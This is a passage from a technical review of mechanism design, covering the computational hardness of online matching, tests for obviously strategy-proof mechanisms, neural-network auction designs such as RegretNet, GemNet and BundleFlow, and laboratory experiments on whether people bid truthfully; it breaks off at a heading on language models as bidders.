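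The constant is very close to 1, so good approximations remain possible. Papadimitriou and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that secures 51% of the online optimum, just above the 50% that is the best possible guarantee against the prophet. It relies on a limit that applies to every seller without foresight. A buyer's arrival is independent of earlier sales, so

Pr[item i goes to buyer t] ≤ Pr[buyer t arrives] · Pr[item i is unsold before t].

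In the earlier example, a buyer who values an item at 1 is followed by one with a 1% chance of valuing it at 100. If the seller sells to the first with probability x, the second gets the item with probability at most 0.01(1 − x). Average welfare is therefore at most x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the online optimum. The prophet exceeds the limit on the second buyer's probability by selling to the first buyer 99% of the time and to the second whenever that buyer values the item at 100.

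Later algorithms achieve at least 65.2% of the online optimum, a ratio of about 1.53. Because they decide buyer by buyer, the method of Banihashem and colleagues can convert them into posted prices without lowering expected welfare.

The PSPACE-hardness proof needs a fixed order, because the seller's choices must come before the tests. *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching* (Teng and Yang, November 2026) proved the first hardness results for random order. For one item, computing the online optimum is #P-hard. In the construction, one buyer is known to value the item at x, which is between 0 and 1, and each of the others values it at 1 with a small known probability and otherwise at 0. When the first of these buyers arrives, the seller should accept x if the probability that any remaining buyer values the item at 1 is less than x. Which buyers remain is random. The online optimum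 grows with x at a rate equal to the probability that the seller accepts x. As x rises past a given level, that probability jumps by an amount that depends on how many groups of buyers have exactly that level as their probability of including someone who values the item at 1. Subset-sum solutions can therefore be counted from the online optimum. The best policy is still easy to follow here, because the seller can see which buyers remain when the buyer with value x arrives. Adding a second buyer whose value is known for certain makes finding the best policy #P-hard too.

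Their second result is that, with many items and buyers all drawn from the same distribution, no approximation scheme exists unless P = NP, even if each buyer wants either of just two items and all sales are worth the same. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide a network's points into two sides with the most links between them.

Each point u has two items, u⁺ and u⁻. Common buyers will take either item of one point, so the first such buyer leaves the seller with one item, whose sign puts u on the plus side or the minus side. Each link between u and v also has rare buyers, some who want u⁺ or v⁺ and others who want u⁻ or v⁻. The seller can serve both kinds if u and v are on opposite sides, but only one kind if they are on the same side. The best policy therefore has to divide the points in a way that is close to the largest cut.

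| Order of arrival | One item | Many items, each buyer wants one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known in advance | Easy | PSPACE-hard to approximate within some constant |
| Random, buyers differ | #P-hard, but an approximation scheme exists | No approximation scheme unless P = NP |
| Buyers all from one distribution | Easy | No approximation scheme unless P = NP |

Chakraborty, Even-Dar and colleagues (2018), in *Approximation Schemes for Sequential Posted Pricing in Multi-Unit Auctions*, considered a seller with K identical units who chooses the order of buyers, makes one offer to each and wants to maximise revenue. If the prices are already set, the seller should approach buyers from the highest price to the lowest. The best prices for a given order can be found by working backwards from the last buyer. Choosing prices and order together is difficult, and they found an approximation scheme for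 it. When K is large, a linear programme gives a fixed list of prices that loses at most a 1/√(2πK) share of the best revenue, even compared with a seller who adjusts the prices and the order after each sale. With 100 units, that is about 4%.

### Testing whether an obviously strategy-proof mechanism exists

Once a designer has chosen an allocation and payments for every combination of types, Golowich and Li's algorithm can determine whether an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism can produce them. It looks for one obvious question at a time, meaning a question that meets the OSP condition on its own.

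1. For each participant, the algorithm draws a line between two types whenever one of them might gain by imitating the other, comparing the worst honest outcome with the best dishonest one.
2. Types connected by a chain of lines must give the same answer. If some participant's types fall into at least two unconnected groups, the algorithm asks which group their type is in.
3. It then repeats the process for each possible answer, using only the types that are still possible.
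4. If it reaches a point where every participant's remaining types are all connected, and the outcome still depends on them, no OSP mechanism exists.

The algorithm never has to go back and try a different question. Ruling out types can't make the worst outcome of an honest answer worse or the best outcome of a lie better, so if answering a question honestly is obviously best, it remains so whatever questions come before it.

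Suppose Alice and Bob each value an item at 1, 2 or 3 in a second-price auction, and Alice wins ties. At the start, all of Alice's types are connected, because if her value is 2 or 3, she may gain nothing by reporting it honestly but would gain by reporting 1 if Bob's value is 1. Bob's types split into two groups, {1} and {2, 3}, because he never wins by reporting 1. The algorithm therefore asks Bob whether his value is 1. If he says no, it can ask Alice the same question, then ask Bob whether his value is 2. The result is an ascending auction, which the algorithm constructs using only the table of outcomes.

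The running time is at most the size of the payoff table times the total number of types, while checking ordinary strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the size of the table. A full table grows exponentially with the number of participants, but a much shorter one is enough if only the number of rivals of each type matters, not who they are. With 30 bidders who can each be one of two types, there are about a billion combinations of reports, but each bidder faces only 30 possible counts of rivals by type. Golowich and Li adapted the algorithm to these shorter tables, and it still runs in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed.

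If a logical circuit describes the rule instead, both checks are co-NP-complete, which means that they are as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and that a "no" answer always has a short proof. Suppose Alice prefers outcome 1 to outcome 0. Reporting truthfully always gives her 0, and lying gives her 1 exactly when the other participants' reports make a certain formula true. The rule is strategy-proof only if no combination of reports makes that formula true. The others don't care about the outcome, so the seller can ask them first and Alice last, which makes the rule OSP whenever it is strategy-proof.

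One profitable lie is a short proof that strategy-proofness fails. Golowich and Li show that, to prove that OSP fails, it is enough to present a set of remaining types at which every participant's types are connected. Ron's chains of types that would all gain by imitating one another are connected in the same way.

### When hardness costs the seller money

Proofs that the exact optimum is hard to find often depend on near-ties in revenue. Daskalakis and colleagues note that all the hard cases in their paper have fully polynomial approximation schemes, whose running time is polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the problem. A seller who can't tell which of two nearly tied bundle prices is better can post either and lose very little. The hardness result matters more to an economist who wants to know what the optimal mechanism looks like, because two mechanisms with nearly equal revenue can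 have completely different structures.

The hardness of approximation is more serious for a seller. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee prices anywhere near the best when values for many unrelated items are correlated. This means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some distributions, which may not resemble those of any real market.

A computer can easily find the best menu, lotteries included, when the problem is small. With five items that each have three possible values, a buyer has 243 types, and the linear programme has 1,458 unknowns and about 59,000 truthfulness conditions. With 12 items there are 531,441 types and about 280 billion conditions, so designers turn to methods such as neural networks, which look for good auctions without a guarantee of finding the best.

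## Computer searches for strategy-proof auctions

Conitzer and Sandholm named this approach automated mechanism design. A researcher fixes a distribution of bidders' values, chooses a family of auctions, searches that family for the auction that earns the most, and measures its revenue on fresh draws from the same distribution. Most searches try to maximise revenue, because VCG already maximises welfare and is easy to run with a few items. The result is an average for one distribution, so it does not provide a worst-case ratio like those proved in earlier sections.

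A linear programme can find the exact optimum, but only in tiny cases. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) solved a case with two bidders, two items and 10 possible values per item, which gives 10,000 combinations of values. With 12 possible values, the programme was too large. Neural networks avoid listing every combination because they compute an outcome for any set of bids. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes their appeal to the complexity of the optimal auctions.

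The standard test is a small auction in which two additive bidders compete for two items, with all four values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. VCG sells each item at the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average, so its expected revenue is 0.667. A reserve price of 0.5 on each item raises this to 0.833, the most that separate sales can earn, but the strategy-proof auction with the highest expected revenue is unknown.

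### Penalising profitable lies

RegretNet, from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), consists of two networks that both take all the bids as input. One computes each bidder's chance of getting each item. The other computes payments, which never exceed what bidders say their items are worth. As *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains, training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of valuations and calculate the revenue if everyone bids honestly.
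2. For each bidder, start with a false bid and adjust it gradually to raise the bidder's utility, while the others stay honest.
3. Change the networks to raise revenue minus a penalty for the gains from lying, and make the penalty heavier if those gains persist.

The average gain from the best lie is the bidder's regret,

E[ max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ],

where uᵢ is the utility of a bidder whose true valuation is vᵢ. An auction with no regret at any valuation is strategy-proof, but training only brings the average close to zero.

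In the test auction, RegretNet earns 0.908 with an average regret of about 0.001. That average could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001 by lying, or that one in a hundred can gain 0.1. The search for lies may also miss a bidder's most profitable one, so true regret may be higher.

Even small regret inflates the revenue figure, which assumes honest bids. Suppose a single buyer's value for one item is uniform between 0 and 1. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. If the seller instead accepts any bid of at least 0.5 and charges 80% of it, honest bidding would earn 0.30 on average. But a buyer with a value of 0.8 can reduce the payment from 0.64 to 0.40 by bidding 0.5, and if every buyer with a value above 0.5 does the same, average revenue is only 0.20. RegretNet's violations of strategy-proofness are far smaller, but they explain how it sometimes earned slightly more than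 the known optimum for truthful auctions.

Researchers can check a trained network exactly with a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that such checks took 21 to 100 minutes per auction. Its version of RegretNet passed them all, and earned more than both Myerson's auction and the second-price auction on 8 of 12 deliberately difficult distributions.

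### Menus that never sell an item twice

Auctions found by searching over menus are exactly strategy-proof, as long as no bidder's report affects their own menu. With one bidder, the computer only has to find good entries and prices. With several, it must also ensure that no two bidders choose the same item.

Affine maximiser auctions avoid this by choosing one allocation for everybody. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes them as modified VCG mechanisms that multiply each bidder's value by a weight and add a bonus to each allocation. The computer learns the weights, the bonuses and the list of allocations. These auctions are exactly strategy-proof, but the best auction may not be an affine maximiser.

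*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) allows any menus. For each bidder, two networks take only the other bidders' reports as input and produce a menu of up to 1,000 entries, each with a price and a chance of getting each item. Training penalises selling the same item twice, which makes this rare, and price changes after training remove the remaining cases.

If an item is sold to two bidders, taking it away from one of them would not work. Bidder 1's report affects bidder 2's menu and therefore bidder 2's choice. If that choice determined what was left for bidder 1, bidder 1 could gain by misreporting.

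Suppose bidder 1 picks item a. Bidder 2 values a at 0.7 and b at 0.6, and would pick both.

| Entry for bidder 2 | Old price | Old gain | New price | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| a and b | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

At the new prices, bidder 2 prefers b alone, which nobody else wants. But bidder 2's menu can't depend on bidder 2's values, so the new prices must also work if those values are different. GemNet therefore takes a grid of possible values and solves a mixed-integer programme for each of bidder 1's possible reports. The programme finds the smallest price changes that prevent double sales for every grid valuation of bidder 2, given what bidder 1 would choose in each case. A solution always exists, because the seller can set prices so high that bidder 2 buys nothing. With more than two bidders, GemNet adjusts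 their menus one after another.

Real bids fall between grid points, so the favourite entry must win by a safety margin, which is 0.05 in the example. If grid values are 0.01 apart, each true value is within 0.005 of a grid value, and the value of two items together can be off by at most 0.01. The menus also change between grid points, but Wang and colleagues limited how quickly the networks' outputs can vary. An entry that leads by more than these changes combined remains the favourite. For each item, a similar margin on the bidders' chances of getting it keeps their total from exceeding 1.

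The margin formula allows a bidder's value to change by one grid step. This is enough for unit-demand bidders and for two items, but an additive bidder's value for five items can change by two and a half steps. The proof of exact strategy-proofness therefore needs a wider margin for larger additive auctions.

Without shortcuts, the test auction would require solving 10,000 programmes that take 2.7 hours each on average, or about three years if solved one after another. The trained menus already avoid double sales for almost two-thirds of the reports, which leaves 3,527 programmes. Most of the choices in these can stay as they are, so each takes only about a second to solve.

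The table gives average revenue when all values are uniform between 0 and 1. AMenuNet is an affine maximiser auction designed by a neural network, and the RegretNet column shows the better of RegretNet and a later variant.

| Bidders and items | VCG | Best separate sales | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet (approximately truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2, additive | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
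| 2 and 5, additive | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 and 3, additive | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 and 5, additive | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |
| 2 and 10, unit-demand | – | – | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 |

GemNet earns between 1.5% and 12% more than AMenuNet. When two additive bidders value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 4 otherwise, the best strategy-proof auction earns 7.4774, according to a formula that Andrew Yao published in 2017. GemNet earned 7.4735 before the price changes and the optimal 7.4774 after them. AMenuNet earned 7.07, and RegretNet earned 7.50, more than any strategy-proof auction can earn.

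### How close the auctions are to the best

Where no formula exists, a search only shows that some level of revenue is achievable. Jiang and colleagues computed ceilings that no strategy-proof auction can exceed, using linear programming duality. Their method assigns a weight to each possible lie. If λ(v′, v) is the weight on a bidder with value v′ pretending to have value v, and f(v) is the probability of v, the bidder's virtual value for an item is

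v − (1/f(v)) · Σ λ(v′, v)(v′ − v), summed over v′.

The subtracted amount is what the seller gives up on bidders with higher values by selling to a bidder with value v, because they could pretend to be that bidder. At each value, the total weight flowing in, including the probability f(v), must equal the total flowing out. Average revenue then cannot exceed the average of the highest virtual value for each item, counting negative ones as zero.

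Suppose a single buyer values one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Putting a weight of 0.5 on the lie "my value is 1" gives the low value a virtual value of 1 − (0.5/0.5) × 1 = 0, while the high value keeps 2. The ceiling on revenue is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, which a price of either 1 or 2 achieves. A weight of 0.25 gives the low value a virtual value of 0.5 and raises the ceiling to 1.25, which is valid but loose. Any weights that balance give a valid ceiling, so a neural network can search among them for lower ones. Jiang and colleagues ensured that the weights balance by using a system of linear equations to convert the network's output into weights.

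They rounded values up to a grid with 50 values per item. For uniform values, they proved that subtracting the effect of rounding gives a ceiling that is valid for the original auction.

| Uniform values | GemNet | Ceiling | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 |

GemNet is therefore within 1.8% of the best possible revenue with two bidders and within 3.7% with three. No strategy-proof auction can achieve RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 with two bidders. Its 1.111 with three bidders is below the ceiling and may or may not be achievable. The GemNet paper's text gives GemNet's revenue with two bidders as 0.8979, which must be an error because it is also above the ceiling. For a non-uniform distribution, Jiang and colleagues found gaps of 3.6% and 5.1%, but the ceilings used to calculate them apply only to the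 rounded values.

GemNet's auctions can also lead to conjectures. When bidder 2's values are fixed, the regions in which bidder 1 gets one item, both or neither resemble those in the optimal auction for a single bidder, which Manelli and Vincent found in 2006. Wang and colleagues conjecture that their design is essentially optimal. The gap of only 1.8% between its revenue and the ceiling supports this for revenue, but the optimal auction could still have a different structure.

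All these results depend on the assumed distribution. If a seller expects a single buyer's value to be uniform between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5. If the value is actually uniform between 0 and 0.6, that price earns 0.083 on average, while a price of 0.3 would earn 0.15. Buyers still have no reason to lie under a posted price or GemNet's menus, however wrong the assumed distribution is. RegretNet offers less protection, because its regret is an average over the assumed distribution and can be much larger under another one.

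### Menus of packages

When items are complements, an entry that lists a separate chance for each item does not determine what the entry is worth to a buyer. Suppose a buyer values items a and b together at 10 and either one alone at nothing. An entry that gives a 50% chance of each item is worth 5 if the two always come together, and nothing if the buyer always gets exactly one of them. An entry must therefore specify chances for whole packages, which soon become too numerous to list as items are added.

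Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2025), in *BundleFlow*, solved this for a single buyer. They represent a package as a list of zeros and ones, one number per item, which makes it a corner of a cube with m dimensions. A differential equation,

ds = φ(t, s) dt,

moves any starting point s through this space until it arrives close to a corner. The search has two stages:

1. A neural network learns the function φ, so that starting points end up near corners and can reach all parts of the cube. No step requires a list of all the packages.
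2. With φ fixed, each menu entry gets a price and up to eight starting points with weights. The computer adjusts all of these to raise revenue on sampled valuations.

An entry is then a lottery over at most eight packages, so the seller can calculate its exact value to the buyer, which keeps the menu exactly strategy-proof. The computer can still reach very different packages, because a small shift in a starting point can lead to another corner.

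The researchers tested BundleFlow on CATS, a standard generator of artificial package bids. They used menus of 5,000 entries, or 20,000 when there were 150 items. They generated 100,000 valuations and set aside 5% to measure revenue. The table shows results for valuations that imitate the sale of neighbouring plots of land, with uniformly distributed private values.

| Menu | 10 items | 50 items | 150 items |
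|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all the items together | 163 | 316 | 315 |
| Large packages, learned prices | 202 | 400 | 329 |
| Separate chances for each item | 189 | 288 | 313 |
| BundleFlow | 196 | 555 | 386 |

With 10 items, a menu can list all 1,023 packages, and BundleFlow has no advantage. In all tests with 50 to 150 items, it earned between 1.11 and 2.23 times as much as the alternatives. Nobody has calculated upper limits on revenue for these cases, so the results show only that BundleFlow earns more than a few simple menus.

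Lotteries appear to matter a great deal. In a similar test with 50 items, revenue fell from 604 to 279 when lotteries were removed and each entry could contain only one package. Part of that drop comes from a poor search, because a single price for all the items earned 319, and a menu of single packages could have included that offer.

### Several bidders who want packages

Nobody has yet combined GemNet and BundleFlow. GemNet needs a grid of each bidder's possible values to adjust its prices. A bidder with a separate value for each package of five items has 31 values, so a grid with ten levels for each would have 10³¹ points, compared with 10,000 for an additive bidder in the test auction.

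One way around this is to serve bidders in turn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 system by Ravindranath and colleagues that alternates between estimating the revenue of its current rule and improving the rule. The system earned up to 13% more than selling each item in a separate optimal auction, with the largest gains when items were complements.

*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) extends RegretNet's approach to package bidding. Its system, CAGraph, earned up to 73.5% more revenue than VCG in artificial auctions and 180% more in a simulated sale of airport slots. VCG is a weak benchmark for revenue, since a simple reserve price earns 25% more than VCG in the two-item test auction.

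CAGraph's allocations may also be impossible to carry out. Suppose three bidders each want a different pair of items from a, b and c, and each has a 50% chance of getting their pair. No item's chances add up to more than 100%. But any two pairs share an item, so the seller can serve only one bidder, and the three bidders' chances add up to 150%. Pham and colleagues replace such allocations with lotteries that the seller can carry out. They measured regret before this step and do not claim that it stays small afterwards.

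The largest published cases are therefore very uneven:

| System | Bidders | Items | Valuations | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet | 3 | 5 | Additive | Exactly, with a wide enough margin |
| GemNet | 8 | 2 | Additive, two possible values per item | Exactly |
| GemNet | 2 | 10 | Unit-demand | Exactly |
| BundleFlow | 1 | 150 | Packages | Exactly |
| CAGraph | 2 | 5 | Packages | Approximately, before the final lottery |

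## Laboratory experiments: whether people report truthfully

Every guarantee so far assumes that bidders follow the strategy that is best for them. Outsiders can rarely check this in a real auction, because only the bidders know their values. Experimenters avoid the problem by setting the values themselves. They privately tell each subject what an imaginary prize is worth to them, and pay the winner that amount minus the price. If a subject with a value of $40 bids $50 in a second-price auction, the experimenter can see that the subject has mistakenly overbid by $10.

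### Sealed bids against rising prices

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Kagel, Harstad and Levin, 1987) compared sealed second-price auctions with ascending ones. Each subject played one format 30 times, with new values every round. Truthful bidding was a dominant strategy in both formats, so the price should always have equalled the second-highest value. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) reports that it did so in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones. Subjects learned to play the ascending auction within a few rounds, while prices in the sealed auction were still too high at the end.

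EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a teaching page, attributes the overbidding to the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at no real cost. If a subject bids $50 for a prize worth $40, the extra $10 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between those two amounts, and the subject then wins at a loss. In most rounds, therefore, overbidders see no sign of their mistake. In an ascending auction, bidders who stay in after the price passes their value lose money whenever they win.

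Overbidding doesn't necessarily reduce welfare. If everybody bids $5 more than their value, the prize still goes to the person who values it most. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examined data that Kagel and Levin had published in 1993 and found that subjects overbid as often over time, but the auctions became more efficient as the overbids became more uniform in size. Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that people who had taken part in ascending auctions later bid closer to their values in sealed ones.

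### Three pairs of games

The 1987 comparison used two groups of subjects per format. Li repeated it in 2015 with 18 groups per format, as part of his test of obvious strategy-proofness (OSP). OSP requires that the worst outcome of honesty be at least as good as the best outcome of a lie. Li's 144 subjects at Ohio State University played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of games. The two games in each pair should produce the same outcome if everyone plays their dominant strategy, but only one is OSP.

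The first pair was the sealed second-price auction and the ascending auction. Prizes were worth between $10 and $130.

Some subjects might do well in an ascending auction because they have seen one before, so the second pair used unfamiliar formats. The computer drew a hidden surcharge X between $0 and $3. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than X, and then paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the ascending version, the price rose by a further X after only one bidder remained, and that bidder won only by staying in until the price stopped.

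In the third pair, which had no bidding, four people divided four cash prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, in an order of priority that the computer drew at random. In one version, everyone submitted a ranked list and the computer gave each person in turn the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In the other, people took turns picking a prize from those left on the screen.

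The table shows the size of the errors. For auctions, this is the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the prize games, it is the share that ended differently than they would have if everyone had played honestly.

| Game | Rounds | Sealed version | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
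| Auction with surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Dividing prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Dividing prizes | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All six differences are statistically significant. They are also large compared with the profit of about $4 that the winner of a standard auction could expect if everybody bid honestly.

When subjects had to submit a list ranking four cash prizes, 29% of the lists were wrong, although the correct order was simply from largest to smallest. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. People with low priority may have thought that the best prize would be gone and that asking for it would waste their first choice, but under this rule an unsuccessful request does not reduce the chance of getting the next prize on the list.

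In 2017 Li ran the prize game again with 404 new subjects, who played it once for prizes up to $15. The sealed version went wrong in 40% of games and the OSP version in 8%. The stakes were twelve times as high as before, but people weren't noticeably more careful.

### Which part of the clock helps

In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders see the price rise and decide as it rises, and in Li's version they also see how many rivals remain. Only deciding as the price rises makes the auction OSP. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarise an experiment that introduced these differences one at a time. They reused Li's interface, instructions and random draws with students in Berlin and added three intermediate formats, with 64 to 72 people in each of the five formats.

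| Format | When people bid | Rising price shown | Rivals' exits shown | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Beforehand | No | No | No |
| Passive clock, exits hidden | Beforehand | Yes | No | No |
| Passive clock, exits shown | Beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live clock, exits hidden | As the price rises | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live clock, exits shown | As the price rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a passive clock, subjects submit sealed bids and then watch a price rise on screen while the computer drops each bidder out at their bid. Subjects cannot change their bids once the price starts rising, so the rules are those of an ordinary second-price auction.

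The live clock with visible exits again produced much smaller errors than the sealed auction. After the first three rounds, about half of this improvement came from watching the passive clock. Another 12%, which is not statistically significant, came from bidding live, and almost 40% came from seeing rivals leave during live bidding. In the sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other formats.

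This is a serious problem for OSP as an explanation of the clock's success. In theory, moving from a passive to a live clock should make it easier to recognise that honesty is the best strategy, but that step had the smallest effect. Seeing rivals exit should make no difference, since each bidder already knows what the prize is worth to them. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy but have to discover it from feedback, and that how the feedback is presented matters a great deal.

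Live bidding did help at the start. In the first round, bids were on average €12 to €15 away from values in the three formats with sealed bids, and €6 to €10 away in the two with live bidding. The passive formats caught up in the second round, after subjects had watched the clock once. The first round is the most relevant for an auction that people enter only once. However, live bidding may have helped because subjects already knew ascending auctions. When the experimenters switched to the unfamiliar surcharge format, live bidding had no advantage even in the first round, though by then everyone had played ten standard auctions.

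Letting subjects see rivals drop out reduced errors significantly only when subjects were bidding live. Subjects on a live clock made smaller errors if, in the previous auction, they had seen a rival drop out at a price close to their own value. The experimenters found this pattern after the fact and had no theory that predicted it.

### Replies and rival explanations

In a 2024 survey, Li accepts that people bid more honestly when a sealed auction is made to look like an ascending one, and asks why this presentation should make the dominant strategy easier to see. One possible answer, based on OSP, is that a person who imagines a rising price no longer has to compare bids case by case. On this view, the passive clock works by leading people to think about an auction that is OSP.

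Li's prize game is stronger evidence for OSP. Subjects in the 2017 version played once, so they could not have learned from feedback, yet the OSP version produced far fewer errors. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch left this game out of their replication, so their results don't explain the difference in errors.

Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, offers another explanation, in which people find the best bid by comparing each bid with its neighbours. Suppose a bidder values a prize at $3.50, bids must be whole dollars, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. The best bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, the bidder must consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to see that it is better than $3, the bidder need only consider a rival bid of $3, against which $4 wins for a gain of $0.50 and $3 ties. Moving any other bid one dollar towards $4 improves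 it, so a bidder who keeps taking such steps ends up at $4. With a live clock the bidder decides on one step at a time, and a passive clock displays the same steps.

Zhang also gives examples where OSP is a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it might yield only 10, while picking 9 might yield 209, so the game isn't OSP. A Sudoku puzzle, by contrast, meets even the strictest standard on Pycia and Troyan's ladder of simplicity, because it involves no rivals and no uncertainty. Zhang's theory fits the passive-clock result, but Zhang wrote it with that result in mind. The paper proposes a new experiment but has no results from it yet.

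### A case where the OSP version did worse

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested an OSP rule outside auctions. Pairs of subjects had to divide 20 units, and each subject wanted a particular amount. A subject's payoff fell by 1 for every unit above or below that amount. One of their illustrations is an instructor dividing 20 hours of tutoring between two assistants.

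The target outcome was set by the uniform rule. If both assistants want more than 10 hours, or both want fewer, each gets 10. Otherwise, the one whose wish is closer to 10 gets the hours they want, and the other gets the rest. With wishes of 17 and 5, for example, the split is 15 and 5. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy under this rule. Each of the 160 subjects used one of four versions.

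| Version | Procedure | Pairs reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Both report at once | 49% |
| In turn | The second person sees the first report | 54% |
| OSP | Both start at 10 and move one unit at a time until someone stops | 44% |
| Live preview | Both report at once, but first see each other's tentative reports and the results | 74% |

The OSP version didn't improve on the sealed one. Subjects chose correctly more often at each step, but they had to get several steps right. If a person makes the right choice 90% of the time, the chance of six right choices in a row is 53%. Mistakes also matter less often in the sealed version. For example, two people who want 3 and 4 units each get 10 whatever they report, as long as neither asks for more than 10.

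The live preview did best by a wide margin. Tentative reports were close to final ones, so subjects could see what their partner was likely to do and respond to it. Seeing rivals' exits on a live clock has a similar effect. Only 24 people used the preview, in two sessions, and the experimenters ran the OSP sessions nearly four years after the others. Subjects also knew what their partners wanted, which bidders in an auction usually don't, so the sealed version may have been easier here than elsewhere.

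### Explanations and advice

Better instructions may not prevent bidding errors, even though two descriptions of the same rule can differ in how clearly they show that honesty is best. In the passive-clock experiment, the instructions told subjects that a rising price would settle the auction, but their first bids were as far from their values as those of subjects in the plain sealed auction. Their bids improved only after they had watched the clock.

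Direct advice doesn't remove errors either. The clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs prominently tells applicants to list jobs in their true order of preference, which is in practice their best strategy. Li reports that 17% of applicants in a survey said they hadn't done so. When recent applicants took part in a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23% submitted false rankings. Participants may have reason to distrust such advice. The clearinghouse wrongly told applicants that truthful ranking was their best strategy under an earlier algorithm, and Google once made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

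### Choosing at a price

In Li's prize game, the version in which people take turns is close to a posted-price sale in which everything is free. Each person sees what is left and chooses once. Only three of the four people have a real choice, so an error rate of 8% per game means that roughly 3 choices in 100 were wrong. The low error rate supports the claim that buyers see no reason to misrepresent their preferences when they choose from what is on offer. It is weak evidence of how well buyers choose among packages, because the subjects only had to find the largest of at most four sums of money.

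Asking people yes-or-no questions about prices they may never face is not enough on its own to make them bid honestly. In one of Harstad's formats, bidders marked which prices on a list they would accept, and the highest accepted price became their bid in a second-price auction. Subjects tended to bid too little, their bids varied widely, and the format improved their later sealed bids less than an ascending auction did.

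### More than one unit

In the simplest experiments with several items, one person bids for two identical units against computer rivals that want one unit each and always bid their values. Suppose the person values each unit at 10, and two rivals value a unit at 7 and 2. If all winners pay the highest losing bid, the person wins both units at 7 each by bidding honestly and gains 6. By bidding for only one unit, they get it at 2 and gain 8. This is called demand reduction, and here it lowers welfare from 20 to 17.

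Under VCG prices, the person pays 2 for one unit or 9 for both, and gains 11 by bidding honestly. An auction with a rising price can produce the same result. When the price reaches 2, the weaker rival drops out. The remaining rival wants only one unit, so the person secures the other for 2. When that rival leaves at 7, the person secures the second unit for 7.

In the laboratory, subjects reduced their demand when everyone paid the same price. The rising-price version of VCG eliminated this behaviour and raised welfare, but it brought in less revenue on average than a sealed-bid auction with a single price. In the example, VCG collects 9, while the single-price auction collects 14 if everyone bids honestly and 4 if one bidder reduces their demand. The seller's revenue therefore depends on how many bidders notice that they can gain by reducing their demand.

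These experiments are much simpler than a combinatorial auction, where a VCG bidder has to value every package and trust the seller's computer to use the reports properly. The subjects dealt with a single prize, a ranking of four sums of money, a quantity to divide, or two identical units. Their errors show that people can have trouble seeing that honest reporting is their best strategy even in such small problems, but not how much welfare a package auction would lose.

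### Stakes and subjects

Li's original subjects earned $37.54 on average in about 90 minutes, so careless play cost them little. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that bidding slightly above or below the true value barely changes expected profit. But low stakes can't fully explain the errors. Raising the stakes twelvefold did not help in the prize game, and people who submitted wrong lists lost $2.30 on average. Some students in Israel and Hungary have ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, even though the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

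Most of the subjects were students who played alone and without advice. A company bidding for a large contract can hire specialists, and Li considers OSP too demanding when participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the auction. Experimenters also tell subjects exactly what the prize is worth, while a real bidder has to estimate its value, and an honest bid based on a poor estimate can still send the item to the wrong buyer.

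### Language models as bidders

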